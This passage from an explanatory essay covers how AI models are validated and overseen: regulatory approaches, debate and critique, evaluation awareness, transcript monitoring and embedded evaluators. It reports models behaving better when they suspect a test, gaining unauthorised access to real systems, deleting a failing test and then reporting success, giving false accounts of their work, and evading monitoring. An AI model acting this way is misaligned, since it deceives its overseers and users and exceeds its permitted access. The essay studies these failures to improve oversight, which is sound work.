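Most of the methods above were developed for models with one narrow job, such as scoring a loan or reading an X-ray. A supervisor could list the model's inputs, find out the right answers, assume the model behaved the same in tests as in use, and read a sizable share of the cases. All of this is harder with a language model that takes questions on any subject or works alone for hours.

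### No list of inputs

The default model had four inputs. If each of the three numerical inputs has ten levels and missed payments is a yes or no, there are only 2,000 kinds of applicant, and a validator could test them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody can write down in advance which way each of them should move the answer. An AI agent also gathers its own inputs as it works, from emails and web pages that the tester may never have seen.

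US bank regulators have not yet addressed this problem. Unlike the guidance it replaced, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. In April 2026, the OCC wrote that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these kinds, "in the near future", but such a request only gathers comments. A bank that wants to validate a chatbot must decide for itself how much of SR 26-2's advice applies.

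### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA went a little further in August 2026, when it asked for feedback on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, the paper considers a "competency-based approach" inspired by how doctors qualify. It cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current rules. The studies propose putting it through something like a medical career, with training, licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.

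The law firm Katten summarises the FDA's version as two steps, non-clinical benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking is roughly like the licensing exam, because the device answers prepared cases away from patients. Clinical confirmation is closer to supervised practice, since it checks whether the device also performs well in medical use.

Exams and supervised practice both test only outcomes unless the graders also mark the reasoning. An exam works for doctors because someone who can pass it has usually learned medicine. Passing is weaker evidence of knowledge in a model, since GPT-5 could answer many image questions without seeing the images. In supervised practice, a senior doctor can ask a trainee why they ordered a scan, but a model's answer to that question may be a justification constructed afterwards. The benchmark would show more about what a model bases its answers on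 if it included intervention tests, such as repeating the questions with the image removed or swapped.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices would grade devices by risk. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the grade depends on how far the software directs or takes action and on the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. A device that is right for the wrong reason isn't producing incorrect outputs yet, so its grade wouldn't reflect the flaw in its reasoning.

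Covington also reports that the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. Monitoring would catch a proxy that fails visibly, but it would miss a case like the radiotherapy model, whose accuracy rose because its decisions harmed patients.

Many of these devices will run on another company's language model, which that company may update. An update could change what the device relies on even if the manufacturer changed nothing, just as a new random seed can. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such updates. It also suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency, which device makers could cite with permission. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

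The paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as competing advice on how to regulate. It isn't even draft guidance, and Covington points out that the key guidance took years to follow a similar 2019 paper on AI devices. In the meantime, some generative devices are reaching patients without the usual review. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

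### When the answer key is wrong

An outcome test needs someone who knows the right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents and graded only the final answers, most of which they had converted to numbers so that a program could check them. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each.

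Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved to be right.

When a model is this accurate, a disagreement with the key is often evidence against the key. Suppose that 5% of the key's answers are wrong, that the model errs on 2% of problems, and that the errors are independent. In about 70% of disagreements, the key alone will be wrong. (These rates are invented.)

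The researchers also rechecked answers only when Astra and a specialist disagreed, so if both had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. Another physicist wouldn't always help, since Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

Some of the other agents' mistakes could still have led to full marks if the questions had matched published papers. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a paper, although the question gave different data. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used a paper's formulas for five dimensions when the question had four. Many contributors had made their problems by altering a published calculation, so the test set worked partly as an intervention test.

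### Debate before a weaker judge

If no person can check an answer directly, two models could argue about it. In AI debate, each model defends a different answer and points out flaws in the other's case, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the answer alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% when weaker language models were the judges, and from 60% to 88% when humans were.

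Debaters can have an advantage over a judge because they can quote a text the judge lacks, but an advanced AI may have one because it reasons better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. Debate did consistently better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer, so a supervisor who must listen to a stronger model should probably hear an opponent too.

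In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. Their calculations allowed a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, to bridge the gap. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

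Critique is a simpler method, in which one model looks for faults in another's work and a person reads the list. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred a model's critiques of faulty code to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with it reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

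All these experiments used models much weaker than today's. Stronger critics should find more flaws, but the work they criticise has also improved, and the RAudit study found that two judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

False alarms are a problem here, as they were for the AI judge of post-hoc reasoning. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right and the judge is 88% accurate on both right and wrong answers, only 13% of the answers it rejects will be wrong.

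Debate doesn't reveal why a model chose its answer either. Researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so its argument is post-hoc by design. As with a formal proof, the supervisor has to judge the argument and ignore how the model found the answer. This works if the supervisor can follow the whole argument, but it gives little idea of what the model will do on the next question.

### When the model recognises a test

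Unlike a lending model, which can't tell a validator's test file from a real application, a language model can often tell when it is being tested. For its newest models, Anthropic measures this awareness with tools that read a model's activations during simulated conversations. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems connected to a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

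As cheema points out, these figures don't show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A simple intervention test can show this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

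This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests how a test could mislead. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of a larger set of similar traps. It did cheat, however, on an ordinary programming task with a real flaw in its scoring, and peralice judged that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Someone who ran only the obvious traps would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was far more honest.

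If a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't, and it suspects a share *s* of the tests, then

observed rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 80% of tests, the auditor observes misbehaviour in 2.8% of them. If it never suspects a test in real use, it misbehaves there 10% of the time.

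A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

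Training may encourage models to look for signs of a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for. The grader's preferences are then a proxy for the user's, and the two agree most closely during a test.

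The methods suffer to different degrees.

| Method | Effect of a model recognising the test |
|---|---|
| Design review | No direct effect, because nobody runs the model |
| Outcome tests, including external validation | Scores describe behaviour under observation, and new data doesn't help if it also looks like a test |
| Intervention tests | An odd edit may reveal the test, so the output could change because of the suspicion and not the edited feature |
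| Reading the chain of thought | The model may write down its suspicion, which warns the auditor, or leave it out |
| Examining activations | Tools may detect unwritten suspicion, but they still record how the model works during a test |

Auditors can avoid much of the problem by studying real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, with possible overlap between the two groups. In one session, an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests successfully. However, auditors can't choose what happens in real sessions, so a rare situation in which the proxy and the truth differ may never come up.

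### Hundreds of millions of transcripts

Pfungst could watch every trial, but Anthropic's search for incidents like the four above covered about 481 million transcripts. A person who spent one minute on each would need around 4,000 working years.

The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent to find the relevant files and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. In the larger search, a quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

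The quick scan probably saved a lot of money. If a review by Claude cost one cent per transcript (an invented price), the second stage would have cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million for reviewing every transcript. But a scan like this works only if the fault leaves a recognisable trace, as internet access does when web addresses appear in the text. A correct answer that depends on a proxy may look exactly like any other correct answer.

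Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but doesn't show how many the search would miss. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. False alarms are also a burden at this scale. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have to read 9,200 of them.

Automated auditors have a harder job when they investigate a model freely than when they search for a known kind of incident. In Bricken and colleagues' 2025 experiments with the reward-pleasing model, an agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If the runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which report was correct. The agents in AuditBench did better, succeeding 58% of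 the time with the best of the tools described earlier, though they could make ten guesses.

Adding human reviewers doesn't guarantee a correction, because a reviewer may trust the model's false explanation over a correct warning. When an automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the reviewer peralice skimmed them, read the model's account of what it had done, and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model's account was false and the grader was right.

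### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are safe despite these problems. The section on misalignment, meaning models with harmful aims, sets out numbered claims, much as a bank's developers would document a model's assumptions. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, the training methods and tests of the models themselves. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

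In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

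The last point matters most for anyone relying on the report. Suppose that such a report would conclude "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Reading that conclusion would then shift the odds by a factor of only 1.1. A single wrong answer from Hans when the questioner didn't know the solution shifted them by 46. (The 90% and 80% are invented.)

An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

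Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had far more of the company's internal data for a second review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying assessment, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence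 had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outside assessors usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release, and too narrow, because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures.

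In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

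OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records.
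- Goodfire will examine the models' internal computations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth group, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. For instance, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers about these limits and how they affect its conclusions.

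When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison holds for where the evaluators work, but much less for their powers.

| | Bank examiner | Device reviewer | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Law | Agreement with the company | Four-month agreement with the company |
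| What they can see | All of the bank's affairs | The manufacturer's application and its answers to questions | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Power over the product | Their agency can order changes | Their agency can refuse authorisation | None | None |
| Publication | Findings usually stay confidential | The agency publishes a summary for many devices | Yes, with some redactions | Yes, with some redactions |

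Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. These ties evidently haven't silenced METR, since its October review was critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it.

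Outside assessors have some advantages over the older professions because they can experiment on the model, which device reviewers normally can't, and publish their findings, which bank examiners rarely can. But they depend on the company for evidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo can report that it didn't get the missing records, but it can't demand them by law as a bank examiner could.
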